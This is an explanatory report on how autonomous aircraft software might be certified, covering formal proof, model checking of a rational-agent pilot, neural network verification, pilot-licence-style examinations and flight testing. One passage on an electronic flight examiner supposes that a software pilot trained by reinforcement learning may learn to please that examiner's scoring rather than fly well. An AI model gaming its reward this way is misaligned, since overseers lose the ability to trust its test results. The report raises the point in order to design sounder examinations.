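Airbus also uses abstract interpretation. By 2009, a tool called Astrée could check control programs of 500,000 lines for errors such as overflows and invalid memory access, with almost no false alarms on the type of program its developers had tuned it for. Urban and Miné later wrote that it could check programs of up to a few million lines. Other tools calculate upper limits on a program's memory use and running time. The timing tool relies on a model of the processor, and such a model would be hard to build for a graphics chip whose maker keeps its scheduling secret.

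Formal proof does save effort, but the savings are not well documented. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing at Airbus, especially during maintenance, but give no figure. They do give figures for Dassault Aviation, which experimented with proof on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Engineers had previously spent about a month on each software release arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the program's internal assumptions. Setting up the tools also took about a month, so Dassault saved no time on the first release but roughly a month on each later one.

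Airbus later set a much larger target of cutting the cost of detailed design and unit verification by 75%. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reported on two medium-sized projects in 2018. Engineers could verify about 90% of the code by unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once someone had supplied the loop invariants. The team acknowledged that it had not reached 75%. It was confident of a 50% saving but had not yet measured it.

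Compilers have also become easier to trust. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. They used a proof assistant, a tool that checks each step of a proof that a person guides. In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. According to *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), from the vendor Aerospace Innovations, this was the first time a developer could claim certification credit for using a compiler on critical avionics software. A proof about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code. CompCert's project page also describes the qualification as a first, and as a huge effort.

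All these proofs are about conventional code with detailed requirements. Similar proofs would be useful for much of a software pilot, including its range calculations and timing, but they would not show whether it makes the decisions a pilot should.

### An agent in the pilot's seat

Webster, Cameron and colleagues at the University of Liverpool and a nearby engineering centre tried to verify a software pilot's decisions. Their paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, describes how they built a simulated uncrewed aircraft in which a program called the Executive takes the pilot's place. The Executive decides when to taxi, avoid another aircraft or divert. A separate flight control system moves the control surfaces, and a route planner works out the paths.

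The Executive is a "rational agent", a program organised around what are metaphorically called beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "altitude 1,000", and a plan is a rule that specifies what to do when a particular event occurs while certain beliefs hold. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, describes an earlier version with 23 plans. One of them responds to an alert about an oncoming aircraft by storing the current phase of flight and switching to "emergency avoid". This design helps certification because a reviewer can read the reason for a decision directly from the beliefs and the plan.

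The team wrote 23 properties for the agent to satisfy. Seven came from the UK's Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot but not written in the rules. The properties are in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". Here are some of them in plain words:

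| What a pilot should do | What the team checked |
|---|---|
| Turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on | Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoid phase |
| Taxi only with permission | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| Pay attention to fuel | The agent never permanently stops asking for the fuel level |
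| Replan around closed airspace | After a closure notice, the agent eventually requests, receives and starts a diversion |
| Keep trying to complete the mission | The agent keeps that goal until it believes the mission is complete |

The translations leave out much of what the rules say. The property for the head-on rule doesn't mention turning right, because the team assumed that the planner would choose a right turn. The same formula also represents two other collision-avoidance rules. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted an hour later would satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues suggest using tools that can check time limits in future work.

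The team used Agent JPF, a model checker that runs the actual agent program and explores each branch. They modelled the sensors as always accurate. Most of the properties held on the first attempt, but some did not, including one that required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading.

The checker found this violation in 5 minutes 41 seconds, after exploring 28 states. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted only two of them, so it could hold an old reading alongside a new one and might approve a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. The team traced the mistake to the plans for taxiing before take-off and added the missing deletion. The checker then took nearly two hours to confirm that the property held, covering 365 states and executing about 1.7 billion program instructions.

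Simulated flights had not revealed this error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. This is good evidence for exhaustive checking, although the program was small and a tester with enough imagination could also have found the error.

### Five hundred feet

One of the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. In the basic model, a sensor reports only that an intruder is too close, so the model contains no distances to check against that limit. The team therefore built a second model with positions, speeds and headings. In it, a single intruder approached head-on at the same altitude and did not turn away.

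With a sensor that could detect the intruder at 20,000 feet, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet. The checker also confirmed that they stayed at least 500 feet apart at each one-metre step in sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet.

The team had based this model on an earlier run of the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator, where the gap was only 820 feet. Aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, while the one in the simulator turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced its gap to 929 feet, and the 500-foot property still held. The remaining difference of 109 feet may be partly due to the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still omitted.

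Both versions of the model made the manoeuvre look safer than it was in the simulator. This did not affect whether it passed, because the rule required only 500 feet. If the rule had required 900 feet, the corrected model would have predicted a pass at 929 feet, but the simulated aircraft would have broken the rule at 820 feet.

Adding detail to a model can also reduce how much the checker covers. In a simple model where a sensor reports either "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both. In a model with positions and speeds, the intruder might never come close enough to trigger the sensor, and the checker would then not examine the agent's response. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

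This work is a demonstration and does not count as certification evidence. The team assumed that a remote pilot could always override the agent, and Agent JPF would need tool qualification before an authority could accept its results.

### A rule for the cargo aeroplane

An engineer could write a similar property for the cargo aeroplane: after an engine failure, the software pilot never steers towards a landing site that it believes is out of gliding range. Let E mean "it believes the engine has stopped", S mean "it is steering towards a chosen site" and R mean "it believes the chosen site is in range". The property is then:

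□((E ∧ S) → R)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Suppose the software pilot has a plan for choosing a site, but the plan runs only when no site has been chosen. A model checker might print this counterexample:

| Step | Event | E | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aeroplane is cruising with no site chosen | False | False | False |
| 2 | The engine stops | True | False | False |
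| 3 | The software pilot chooses a field 9 kilometres away | True | False | True |
| 4 | It steers towards the field | True | True | True |
| 5 | The headwind rises and the new range is 8 kilometres, with the field still 8.5 kilometres away | True | True | False |

The property fails at step 5 because the software pilot has updated its range but has no plan for reconsidering the field. The software pilot would pass a test with steady wind.

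The programmer could add a plan that drops the field and chooses again. The checker might still report a failure if the software pilot updates the range in one step and drops the field in the next. The programmer would then have to combine the two steps, or the engineer would have to change the property to allow a short delay.

A software pilot that never steered anywhere would also satisfy the property, because S would always be false. The engineer therefore needs another property requiring it to act. If P means "it believes some site is in range", a first attempt would be:

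□((E ∧ P) → ◇S)

This has the same weakness as the Liverpool properties, since "eventually" could mean after the last site has gone out of range. The engineer would need to add a time limit, which could easily be wrong, as the 60-second deadline discussed earlier shows. Neither property covers the case where no site is in range.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can write a contract for the cargo aeroplane's range calculation, but they have no detailed requirements for the parts of the neural network that classifies a field as clear or not. They can still try to prove properties of the network's outputs.

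The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in tables of about two gigabytes, and researchers later trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance between the two aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

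Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers, connected by about 13,000 weights. A neuron has two cases: it outputs zero if its input is negative, and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Three hundred neurons therefore have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids checking most of these combinations by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of encounters with an aircraft straight ahead and closing. They also found that one network could advise a needless change of turn when the other aircraft was well separated vertically. Some of the proofs took the solver many hours.

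Verifiers have since improved a lot. By 2025 the best could handle some image networks with millions of weights, but usually for a much narrower property called local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture would change the network's answer.

A toy network shows how such a proof can work. Suppose it judges a field from a single brightness value x, using two neurons:

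a = max(0, 2x − 0.8)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

The network classifies the field as clear if the score, b − 2a, is above zero. For a picture with brightness 0.5, the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the brightness could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, a lies between 0.18 and 0.22 and b between 0.49 and 0.51. The lowest possible score is 0.49 − 0.44 = 0.05, so the answer is "clear" throughout the range. At brightness 0.53, the score would be 0.47 − 0.52 = −0.05, and the network would classify the field as blocked.

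Engineers could write properties covering whole classes of encounters for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, but nobody has a formula that picks out all the pictures containing a fence. Local robustness avoids the need for one by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled, though it covers only near-copies of that picture. It also doesn't show that the network reads the original picture correctly. If the network overlooks a fence there, a verifier may still prove that it overlooks the same fence in slightly brighter light.

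Rounding can also undermine a proof. Urban and Miné note that some tools are sound only for exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A proof about a network that uses exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the version with one-byte weights that runs on the aeroplane's chip.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to relying on proof is that it covers only the model and the stated property. A proof can succeed even when the model is wrong about the world or the rule is incomplete. The A320's designers could have proved that its software blocked the thrust reversers below a load of 6.3 tons, and the aeroplane would still have overrun the runway. Similarly, the Liverpool agent satisfied a rule that it must keep trying to complete its mission. The researchers acknowledged that it might be better to let it give up, and an agent flying a cargo aeroplane with a stopped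 engine should certainly give up its mission.

But the objection applies to testing too, since testers also work from the requirements. Proof is at least better at finding unexpected combinations of events within the model. The flaw behind Qantas flight 72 depended on two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A model checker could have found that sequence without engineers having to think of the interval, if they had let false readings arrive at any time and required the aeroplane not to pitch down because of them.

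A monitor can check a proof's assumptions in flight. Suppose a proof about the cargo aeroplane assumes that it travels ten metres forward for each metre it sinks. At 40 metres per second, it should lose 80 metres of height in 20 seconds. If it loses 100, perhaps because of ice on the wings, it is travelling only about eight metres forward for each metre it sinks. From 1,100 metres up, its remaining range is then 8.8 kilometres instead of 11. A simple monitor could detect this and make the software pilot choose a landing site again, which would help if there were a nearer one.

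Such a monitor works because the aeroplane can measure its own height and speed. It has no similar way to check the assumption that the camera would have shown any fence. Engineers can also monitor only the assumptions they have identified, and they may have missed the most dangerous ones.

Another reply is to prove less. Patchett and colleagues accept that nobody can model the real world accurately, so they propose proving properties of the decision-making software alone and testing the simplified model of the world that the proofs use. Fisher and colleagues also separate a system into layers so that each can have its own kind of evidence. For the cargo aeroplane, the proof would establish that the software pilot never steers towards a field it believes is out of range, but other evidence would have to show that its beliefs about range are accurate.

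This division is sensible, and the narrower claim is still useful, because nobody has ever proved anything about a crew's decisions. But the division works only if the software pilot has a separate decision-making part with explicit beliefs and rules. A developer who trained a single neural network to turn camera pictures directly into steering commands would have no such part to verify. Even with a separate part, the software pilot can follow every proved rule and still hit a fence if the camera network classifies a fenced field as clear.

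## What does a pilot's licence establish, and could software be examined the same way?

Aviation authorities cannot prove what a human pilot will decide, so they examine the pilot in stages against published standards. They then rely on the pilot to handle situations that no examiner could set up.

### What the authorities check

An airline pilot earns several licences (the FAA calls them certificates) on the way up. Each takes much the same form: a medical examination, a theory test, a minimum number of flying hours and a flight with an examiner. These are the main requirements for airline pilots:

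| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for the full airline licence | 23 | 21 |
| Flying hours for that licence | 1,500 | 1,500, at least 500 of them in multi-pilot operations |
| Hours needed to start as an airline co-pilot | 1,500, or 750 to 1,250 for military pilots and some graduates | About 200 |
| Theory | One test with a pass mark of 70%, after a course | 13 papers, each with a pass mark of 75% |
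| Medical examination | Every 12 months; every 6 for captains aged 40 or over | Every 12 months; every 6 from the age of 60 |
| Regular checks | For captains, a yearly check, with another check or simulator training in between | A check by the airline every 6 months, and a yearly renewal of the type rating |

A type rating is permission to fly one particular model. Pilots need one for any jet or large aeroplane. To get it, they must pass a flight test in that model or its simulator.

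The flight test samples a few tasks. A candidate for the US airline licence, for example, must fly a steep turn without straying more than 100 feet in height or 10 knots in speed. The US tests for private and commercial licences in single-engine aeroplanes include the problem that the cargo aeroplane faces. The examiner closes the throttle, and the candidate must hold the best gliding speed to within 10 knots and choose a suitable place to land, allowing for height, wind, terrain and obstacles. The examiner normally ends the exercise well above the ground, so does not see whether the landing would have succeeded.

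Instructors and examiners must also demonstrate skills, knowledge and attitude to obtain and renew their certificates, under EASA's *FCL.001 Competent authority*. EASA's *FCL.905.FI FI* lists 500 hours in multi-pilot operations among the conditions for an ordinary flight instructor to teach such operations on smaller aeroplanes. To keep the test independent, European rules bar examiners from testing candidates to whom they gave more than a quarter of the required flight instruction.

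Authorities approve each simulator individually and re-evaluate it regularly. The best ones, graded level D, are realistic enough that an experienced pilot can use one for almost all the training for a new aircraft type and for the test.

### Do 1,500 hours make a safer pilot?

Until 2013, a US airline could hire a co-pilot with a commercial licence and 250 hours of flying. Congress ordered a higher minimum after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had about 3,400 hours and the co-pilot about 2,200, so both had enough hours to meet the new rule. But the captain had failed several flight tests during his career before passing them on later attempts.

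There is little evidence that the rule made flying safer. US passenger airlines had no crash on that scale until January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington and 67 people died. But that period began more than four years before the rule took effect, and the FAA also tightened its requirements for rest and stall training during it. European airlines also have very low accident rates, and they hire co-pilots with about 200 hours.

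The Pilot Source Study, which US university researchers began in 2010, looked at how new co-pilots performed in regional airlines' training. Those who did best typically had between 500 and 1,000 flight hours and a degree from an accredited flying programme. The study measured training results, not accidents, but it suggests that the content of the hours matters more than the total. A pilot who has towed banners along the same beach for 1,000 hours has met far fewer problems than you would expect from the logbook. The same caution would apply to a developer's claim that a software pilot had flown a million simulated hours.

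### Why is such a short test enough?

A flight test of a couple of hours can justify trust in a pilot who may go on to fly 20,000 hours, partly because the examiner also relies on an instructor's judgement. In the US, an instructor has to certify that the candidate is ready, usually after watching months of mistakes and corrections.

The US Navy relies even more on knowing a pilot over a long period. According to Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, a pilot training to be a helicopter aircraft commander joins a squadron for about three years, completes a syllabus, builds up flying experience and faces an oral board. The commanding officer then decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement when things go wrong. Costello and Xu call this a trust process, as opposed to the engineering process that clears the helicopter itself.

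The examiner can also infer a lot from a small sample because the candidate is human. If a candidate gliding towards a stubble field explains that the greener field next to it probably has a ditch along the edge, the examiner learns that this person can read a landscape, has some idea of how farms work and is thinking ahead. Someone who can do this over wheat stubble can very likely do it over barley stubble too.

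Mark Roboff, who chaired SAE International's committee on AI in aviation, pointed out in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that examiners rely on ground school and a flight test to assess pilots. They don't measure the activity of a pilot's neurons, and wouldn't know how to interpret the measurements. Roboff suggested that authorities could treat neural networks similarly, with suitable training data in place of ground school and a demanding set of simulations in place of the flight test.

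The analogy answers one objection to neural networks, that nobody can read them, but it leaves out what the examiner already knows about people. Fisher and colleagues list abilities that aviation assumes in a pilot without testing them. Here are some of their assumptions, applied to the cargo aeroplane:

| What the examiner assumes | What could go wrong with a software pilot |
|---|---|
| The pilot recognises trouble from an unfamiliar noise or vibration | It has no microphone, or no input that represents vibration |
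| The pilot notices obvious damage, such as a missing piece of wing | It plans a glide of ten metres forward for each metre down, as if the wing were whole |
| The pilot has everyday knowledge and some experience of life | It picks a flat, open school playing field at lunchtime |
| The pilot wants to survive and doesn't want to hurt anyone | It gives no weight to people on the ground unless its designers have provided for them |

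The sight test in a pilot's medical examination checks whether the candidate can read small letters at a distance. It doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a fence, because people who can see a fence clearly are assumed to know what it is. A camera could pass an equivalent test of sharpness even if the network processing its images failed to detect the fence.

Fisher and colleagues give a real case in which common sense mattered. An engine exploded in flight and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. No single alert described what had happened, but the pilot worked it out and landed safely.

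Assumptions about people can fail too. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He held a valid licence and medical certificate. The assumptions are still reasonable because such cases are extremely rare among pilots. Nobody has a comparable population of software pilots from which to judge what is normal.

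### Deriving requirements from the licence

Fisher and colleagues propose deriving requirements for software from the human licence. For each ability the licence tests, the analyst asks how a program could demonstrate it. The analyst then does the same for abilities the licence assumes without testing, for the laws that apply and for the equipment the human would have used.

Software often needs a different form of test from the one given to human pilots. A written exam works for people because nobody can memorise every possible answer, so a good mark suggests some understanding. A program could store all the answers without being able to apply any of them. Fisher and colleagues would therefore test the software in scenarios based on the exam questions, or prove that it always applies the relevant rule.

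An examiner could turn a theory question about how a headwind affects gliding distance into a choice of landing fields. Gliding from 1,200 metres, the cargo aeroplane stays up for 300 seconds and covers 12 kilometres in still air. In a headwind of 10 metres per second, its ground speed falls from 40 to 30 metres per second, so it covers only 9 kilometres. The examiner could place a good field 10 kilometres upwind and a poorer one 7 kilometres away. A software pilot that heads for the good field can't reach it, so it fails the question whatever information it has stored about headwinds.

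Software needs more than a list of the laws it must follow, because a good pilot sometimes breaks a rule. Fisher and colleagues imagine an uncrewed aircraft that is about to crash and can either enter a forbidden but unpopulated area or come down among people. It should enter the forbidden area and tell air traffic control. Developers therefore have to specify which rules take priority and how the software would recognise when to break one. For the cargo aeroplane, they would have to decide in advance whether a closed military runway is a better choice than an open field beside a road.

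Cockpit designers assume an operator with hands, human reaction times and a tendency to get confused in certain ways. A developer can have the software use the existing interface, add a second one or replace the original. Replacing it may remove information that nobody planned for the cockpit to provide, such as a change in the sound of the engine that the pilot could hear through the wall.

Some requirements for a pilot's licence wouldn't apply to software. An autopilot used only in cruise doesn't need to show that it can land, and Fisher and colleagues see no need to test software for a big ego or impulsiveness.

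This is a sensible way to find missing requirements, and it would probably catch several that engineers working from an aircraft specification would overlook. The untested assumptions are harder to list. People leave them unsaid because they seem obvious, so a committee of experienced pilots may be the worst group to identify them. The method also cannot show when the list is complete.

### A flight school for software

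Regli and Annighoefer (2022), in *An Anthropomorphic Approach to establish an Additional Layer of Trustworthiness*, go further and propose examining software within the existing system of pilot training and checking. Independent assessors would run "black-box" tests, which look only at what the software does and not at how it works. These tests would supplement the usual evidence about how developers built the software. According to Age of AI's *Would You Fly With an AI Pilot?*, Regli has experience of the pilot system as an airline pilot and a Swiss Air Force drone pilot.

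ILS Stuttgart has since begun to build a school for software pilots. *Trusting AI Pilots?* describes a commercial flight simulator with an electronic flight instructor and examiner. The researchers write each exercise, from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies, in a machine-readable formal language. The instructor demonstrates the exercise, and the software pilot learns by imitation. The examiner then scores safety, stability, control inputs, adherence to tolerances, progress towards the objective and economy.

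The examiner tracks how far the aircraft departs from its target values, using a rolling average and a rolling standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary. Suppose the target gliding speed is 40 metres per second. Readings of 38, 42, 38 and 42 have an average error of zero but a standard deviation of 2, because the candidate keeps correcting past the right speed. Four readings of 42 have an average error of 2 and a standard deviation of zero, because the candidate is flying steadily at the wrong speed. Separating the two faults is useful because an instructor would correct them differently.

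Scores like these suit tasks with a target value. Choosing between two poor fields to land in has no target value, so a software pilot could get a perfect score for its approach even if it chose the wrong field. Before the examiner program could mark the choice, someone would have to write down what makes a field wrong, which raises the problem of incomplete requirements again.

The electronic examiner also gives the software feedback during training. The training method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a program to raise its score, so the software may learn whatever this particular examiner scores highly. If the scoring overlooked a late turn, training would not penalise it. The final test would need different exercises and preferably a different examiner, for the same reason that Europe limits when examiners may test candidates they have taught.

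### Software in a trainee controller's exam

Researchers have already tested software on part of a regulated aviation examination, though it was for air traffic controllers rather than pilots. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the first course that trainees take at NATS, the main UK air traffic control provider. The real course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in imaginary airspace. Developers could use copies of these exercises as often as they liked, but they could not see the examination exercises.

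Two programs took the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths. Each controlled three half-hour simulations while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then judged the reports as a whole, with no fixed pass mark, as the college does for human trainees. The team left out radio communication and "human factors", such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

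In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which means handing aircraft over to neighbouring controllers as agreed, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. Hawk's developers revised it using the written comments, and in August it passed in coordination, planning and controlling. It still failed in safety, and a trainee has to pass in every area.

Hawk's safety result shows why a human examiner was useful. Hawk kept the aircraft far enough apart throughout, so a program that measured only distances would have passed it. But the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk had failed to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller never spoke again. Hawk had left some aircraft on paths that were safe only if it kept issuing instructions and everyone responded as predicted.

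Carvell and colleagues also tested how consistently examiners grade. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. This is well short of complete agreement, but the instructors were about as consistent when grading software as when grading people.

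The improvement between January and August is harder to interpret. Hawk was apparently tested on the same three exercises both times, and its developers had read detailed comments on its mistakes in between. They changed its general logic rather than its answers to particular situations, so the progress may well be real, but improvement on new exercises would have been more convincing.

### Choosing a landing zone on paper

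The experiments closest to the cargo aeroplane's problem concern helicopters. US Navy and Marine Corps crews often land in unprepared places, such as a field or a gap between buildings. Before landing, the pilot checks the zone's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, an escape route and the engine power available. Trainees spend 17 sessions and 36 flight hours on this task.

Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, followed junior pilots through their training and turned the checks into ten conditions. If any condition fails, the software must abandon the approach and fly the escape route. The software can therefore choose freely within limits, and the authority needs assurance only about what happens at those limits.

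They checked the logic with a theorem prover and tried it on 11 imaginary landing zones. One zone met every condition, and the other ten each failed exactly one condition. The software model accepted only the zone that met them all. Four senior officers agreed that the procedure adequately represented a qualified commander, provided its assumptions were true.

Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions. In the model, "clear of obstructions" is either true or false. Costello and Xu assume that the software can tell which obstacles matter and that its sensors give it an adequate picture of the surroundings. An experienced pilot spends much of the approach making these judgments.

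### Landing zones in the real world

Aurora Flight Sciences had already tested this between December 2017 and May 2018 with a modified UH-1 helicopter whose software scanned the ground with a laser, chose a landing spot and landed. A safety pilot was aboard, ready to take over. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, later treated the flights as if they had been an official test programme.

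The first six flights, in Virginia, followed a script. The test team put equipment cases in the landing zones to see whether the software would avoid them. During some approaches, someone drove a golf cart into the zone, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. It made 33 landings without a safety problem. Costello and colleagues had set the pass mark at 25, but for flights that Aurora had designed as demonstrations.

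The score sheet shows no failures, but the pilots noted problems with how the software chose landing spots. Once it had found an acceptable spot, it stopped looking for a better one. On the first flight, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every written requirement, but the safety pilot took over and landed elsewhere.

The helicopter then went to a Marine base in the Californian desert for 15 flights, most of them in support of a large exercise. The Marines chose the landing zones, and nobody had cleared the brush. The researchers counted 46 landings by the software, although their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47. The safety pilot considered one of them a full brownout, in which dust hides the ground from the crew, and a human pilot would have found that landing very hard.

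The software had much more trouble with shrubs. On the first desert flight, it rejected two of four zones where the safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed with careful work by the crew. The software counted anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including tumbleweeds, which the rotor wind would have blown away. On a later flight, Marines needed water in a place with a lot of foliage. The software couldn't find a spot that met its criteria, so the safety pilot landed by hand.

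On another flight, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is their standard practice. The software treated the sandbags as obstacles and selected a different landing spot. The safety pilot took over again because the helicopter had to land at the marked spot to refuel.

Senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders reviewed the results and unanimously refused to trust the software with a commander's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear it for the task, although they found that none of its decisions would have been unsafe. It failed because it was too cautious and didn't recognize what people on the ground were trying to tell it.

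This kind of caution is acceptable in a helicopter with a working engine, because it can turn away and try somewhere else. For the cargo aeroplane with its engine stopped, rejecting every field because of some tall grass would be catastrophic. To find out whether the aeroplane's software pilot was safe, an examiner would have to include places where every option was poor and the pilot should accept one of them.

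These flights are weak evidence about what software can do now. Aurora built a demonstrator that it never intended for service, a single test pilot supplied most of the judgements, and image recognition has improved a lot since 2018. A current system might well recognise a tumbleweed, and perhaps the sandbags too. The experiment is more useful as a lesson in designing examinations, because the software looked ready while engineers chose the obstacles, and its weaknesses appeared on the first flight after other people started choosing the landing zones.

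Costello's dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how sensors can degrade until they no longer provide enough information for a sound decision, a problem that a one-off test would miss. He used simulations to show how to measure whether the information is still good enough for a given task. For a software pilot, this measurement could serve some of the purpose of a pilot's medical, and it could be made on every flight instead of once or twice a year.

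### One candidate in every cockpit

The strongest objection to examining software like a person is that software that handles the situations in the exam may still fail in others that look similar to the examiner. A human pilot who copes with wheat stubble will cope with barley, because both tasks draw on the same understanding. An examiner can't assume this about a neural network, because its answer may depend on some feature of the picture that no person would notice. The toy network described earlier, for example, called a field clear at one brightness and blocked at a slightly higher one.

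Any such weakness is more serious in software that is copied across a fleet. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) observes that variety among human operators gives some protection against a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose a rare kind of evening light would mislead 2% of human pilots, and 50 aeroplanes make forced landings in it over several years. On average, one pilot is misled and has an accident. If all 50 aeroplanes instead carry the same software, and there is a 2% chance that the light misleads it, the average is still one accident (0.02 × 50 = 1), but there is a 98% chance of no accidents and a 2% chance of 50.

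In practice, the operator would presumably ground the fleet after the first few crashes, and a single correction would then fix every copy. Nobody can do that for a weakness shared by some unknown 2% of pilots. Lohn also notes that variety among human operators has a drawback, because testing every one of them in depth is impractical. Copies of the same software can be examined as a single candidate.

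A human pilot who learns something after the test is still the same person, and examiners reasonably expect experience to help. A software pilot, however, may lose an ability after an update, especially after retraining, so its examination result applies only to the version that was examined.

Lohn concluded in 2020 that licensing AI as an operator was promising but not a near-term solution, and that standards for software were a better fit. Official policy still favours a similar approach. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety includes the principle that AI is a tool and should not be treated like a human. In 2025, the FAA proposed assigning the automation of each task to one of four categories, which would help determine how reliable the system must be and what qualifications its pilot needs. Under this approach, the authority can require less of the pilot as the automation does more, but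 it still treats the automation as equipment.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants authorities to certify AI to the same standard as any other system. Its paper *AI in Civil Aviation* says this requires the AI's workings to be transparent and open to scrutiny. Airline pilots have an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a software pilot passes its examination and then crashes, investigators need to find out why, and an examination of its behaviour alone would give them little to start from.

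### Fourteen thousand engine failures

Software has advantages as a candidate that no human can match. It can take the same test again and again without getting tired, and an examiner can prevent it from remembering the last attempt. Suppose the examiners build ten landscapes for the cargo aeroplane and stop the engine at 12 different heights, with eight wind directions, three wind strengths and five kinds of light:

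10 × 12 × 8 × 3 × 5 = 14,400 examinations

At five minutes each, that comes to 1,200 hours of flying without an engine, nearly as much as the total flying time the United States requires of an airline pilot. Twenty computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish in six hours, so the developer could repeat the whole set after every update.

The computer can also record every input and output. If the software pilot chooses a bad field, the examiner can rerun the flight with the fence moved ten metres or the sun slightly higher, until it is clear what affected the choice. A human candidate can explain a decision, but the explanation may be mistaken, and the examiner can't repeat the situation without the candidate remembering it.

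The 14,400 flights are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all take place over only ten landscapes. If none of those landscapes contains an electric fence with thin white tape, the software pilot has never faced one. For statistical reasons, any given number of successful tests also proves less than one might hope, and this applies to test flights as well.

Authorities approve simulators for people, so the picture has to look realistic to a person. A network might rely on details that a person ignores, such as the texture of simulated grass, and perform differently over real grass. Carvell and colleagues had an easier task because their programs worked from positions and headings instead of pictures. Even so, they compared their simulator with recordings from the training college, and in one of the three exercises they had to check about 8% of aircraft by hand because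 these strayed outside the limits that instructors had suggested. Examiners of a software pilot would need similar evidence for the camera images, including a comparison with real flights.

An electronic examiner can score 14,400 flights, but only against criteria that are written down and that a program can measure. The safety standard that Hawk failed was written down, but it took an experienced controller to judge whether each instruction met it. The safety pilot who disliked the spot beside the road was applying a standard that was missing from the requirements. Human examiners couldn't watch every flight, but they could watch 200 five-minute glides in about 17 hours. It would make sense to give them the flights in which the electronic examiner's scores were borderline or two versions of the software disagreed, along with some chosen at random.

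### What a pass would be worth

An authority could reasonably accept a pass as evidence that one version of the software, on one type of computer, handled a stated range of situations as well as experienced examiners would expect of a pilot. Software certification doesn't provide this evidence because it compares code with its requirements. Examiners can notice a foolish choice even when it breaks no rule, and they might be the first people to ask why the cargo aeroplane had headed for the playing field.

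Passing the examination would not show that the software made bad choices at most once in a billion flight hours, and it would provide little evidence about situations unlike those in the test. It also would not show that the computer would keep running, or that the software would behave the same way after an update. Regli and Annighoefer therefore seem right to describe their scheme as an additional layer. An authority that treated the examination as a licence and dropped the other evidence would be relying on an inference that works for people because of what people have in common.

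A failure would be easier to interpret. If the software pilot steered into a clearly visible fence in good light, the authority could refuse approval at once, without needing to understand the network or estimate a failure rate. The examination would be cheap enough to run early in development, when the developer could still correct the faults it revealed. To keep it useful, the authority would have to include some landscapes the developer had never seen, and replace them once the developer had learned from the software's mistakes which fences they contained.

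## How much can flight testing and service experience prove?

The most direct way to learn how often a system fails is to fly it and count the failures, and this works even when nobody understands the software. But catastrophic failures are supposed to be so rare that almost no amount of flying is enough to measure how often they happen.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn = 3. An engineer who has seen no failures in n hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that:

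λ < 3/n

If the rate were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure by then.

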